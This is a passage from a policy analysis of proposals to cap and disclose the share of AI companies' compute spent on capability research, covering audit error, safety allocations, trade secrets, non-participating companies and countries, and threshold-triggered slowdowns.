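| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute used for capability research falls by 46 percentage points, and 32 of those points go to serving customers. The company can therefore earn more from its existing models while it slows the development of new ones.

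Dean and Larsen don't think the basic system of logs and classification is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could still limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported a cut from 66% to 20% might really be using 26%. The true cut would remain very large, at 40 points instead of 46. If the company had also exaggerated its starting point and really begun at 60%, the cut would be 34 points.

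Measured against the limit, the same error looks worse. A company that used 26% under a 20% cap would be doing 30% more capability research than the rules allowed. An audit this accurate could show that a company had made a drastic cut, but it could not reliably distinguish 20% from 15%. (If the 6% refers to the reported share instead of total compute, the error is only about one point and hardly matters.)

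The disclosures give shares of compute, though, and a company's total compute keeps growing. If the total doubled every seven months, for example, using 20% of it for capability research after a year would take as much compute as using 66% did at the start. A cap on the share would have to fall over time to hold the amount steady, and an error of six percentage points would matter more as the cap fell.

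Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates a cap as about as good as the rule on using older models, or slightly better, and describes combining the two as ideal. A cap slows research at once, while the rule's effect builds up over time. The rule may be easier for sceptics to accept, since it would have little downside if AI turned out not to improve itself quickly.

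Some of the extra compute for safety could instead come from compute used to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, and leaves capability research alone. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. A company could do this without falling behind technically, although it would lose revenue. But auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is much harder than distinguishing research from serving customers. The result also depends on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves.

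### Disputed classifications and trade secrets

Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents and make the model more useful. Dean and Larsen's broad definition makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety research. But under a cap, it also makes safety work that improves capability compete with ordinary capability research for the same compute.

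The AI Futures Project tries to avoid arguments over what counts as safety research by requiring companies to publish the results. Its plan would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research, with the code and results made public except in limited cases. A company that used the safety allocation for capability research would be funding work that all its competitors could use. However, companies might keep their most advanced models and code out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

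Auditors would see much more than the public, including code, data and some transcripts. Even the public figures could reveal a company's plans. If the share of its compute used for capability research jumped from 40% to 60% between two reports, competitors might guess that it had started a large training run. Less frequent reports would reveal less, but would also give a cheater more time before the next report.

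Checking only narrow claims, which Amodo calls structured transparency, would also help here. A company could prove that its share was below 20% without revealing the exact figure. The Institute for Progress is less worried about secrecy. It argues that the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity of that information.

### Companies and countries outside the scheme

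A company that stayed out of a voluntary scheme could keep racing while the others held back. How much that mattered would depend on the company's size. A member that limited capability research to 20% of its compute would still put more compute into it than an outsider using 66%, as long as the outsider had less than 30% as much compute in total. Small outsiders would therefore be a limited threat at first, though they could catch up by raising money or copying published work. An outsider of similar size to the members would be a serious threat, and it would probably join only if a law required it.

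The same arithmetic applies to other countries. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies used 20% of their compute for capability research and Chinese companies used 66%, the American total for that research would still be 2.7 times as large. But Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its compute while four American companies split theirs equally. Each American company would then have only about two-thirds as much compute for capability research as the single Chinese project.

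Chinese developers' progress depends on what they learn from American models and algorithms as well as on compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It argues that a domestic slowdown is still worthwhile, partly because Chinese companies would have less to copy. It adds that the US government could let American companies speed up again if China came close. A purely domestic agreement would therefore probably last about a year, unless China slowed down too.

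### Information without an obligation

Disclosure alone does not oblige a company to change anything. It could calm competitors in an assurance game, but it could also speed up a race between companies that want to race. The same is true of states giving each other advance notice of training runs.

Larsen and Dean hope that disclosure will start a "race to the top", since competitors and the public could trust a company that said it was slowing down. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests that if everyone trusted independent assessments of each company's risk, companies could gradually reduce the danger together, as players sometimes cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It adds that this cooperation would be fragile, since any leading company could restart the race.

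If companies disclosed their compute use, they could take turns cutting the share they use for research. Each cut would have to be larger than the possible error in the disclosures, so an error of six percentage points would allow at most seven verifiable steps between 66% and 20%. Reports every two weeks would at least let competitors respond quickly by moving chips from customers back to research.

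### Slowing down only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version of pacing. The government would decide which kinds of automated AI research might cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. A threshold could be a certain rate of improvement in AI capabilities, or an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from the risky research to serving customers, developing new applications, safety research or defences against AI-related harm. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

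This would place little burden on companies if the feared acceleration never came, so people who disagree about the danger might accept it. Dean and Larsen's cap would burden companies from the start, but it would not depend on anyone recognising the danger in time. A threshold also gives companies a reason to hide what their models can do, especially if only the company that crossed it had to slow down, because its competitors could then catch up. Applying the rule to every leading company would weaken that incentive and fit the Institute's principle that policy should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies.

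The two proposals also differ on disclosure. The Institute wants companies to publish voluntarily how they divide their compute, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to information about managing risks. Dean and Larsen want companies to be legally liable for false figures as soon as possible. But the Institute's plan would need similar records once AI crossed a threshold, because the government would have to check that companies had moved their compute. The government would also need to know how they had divided it beforehand, so companies would have to start keeping these records well before anyone asked them to slow down.
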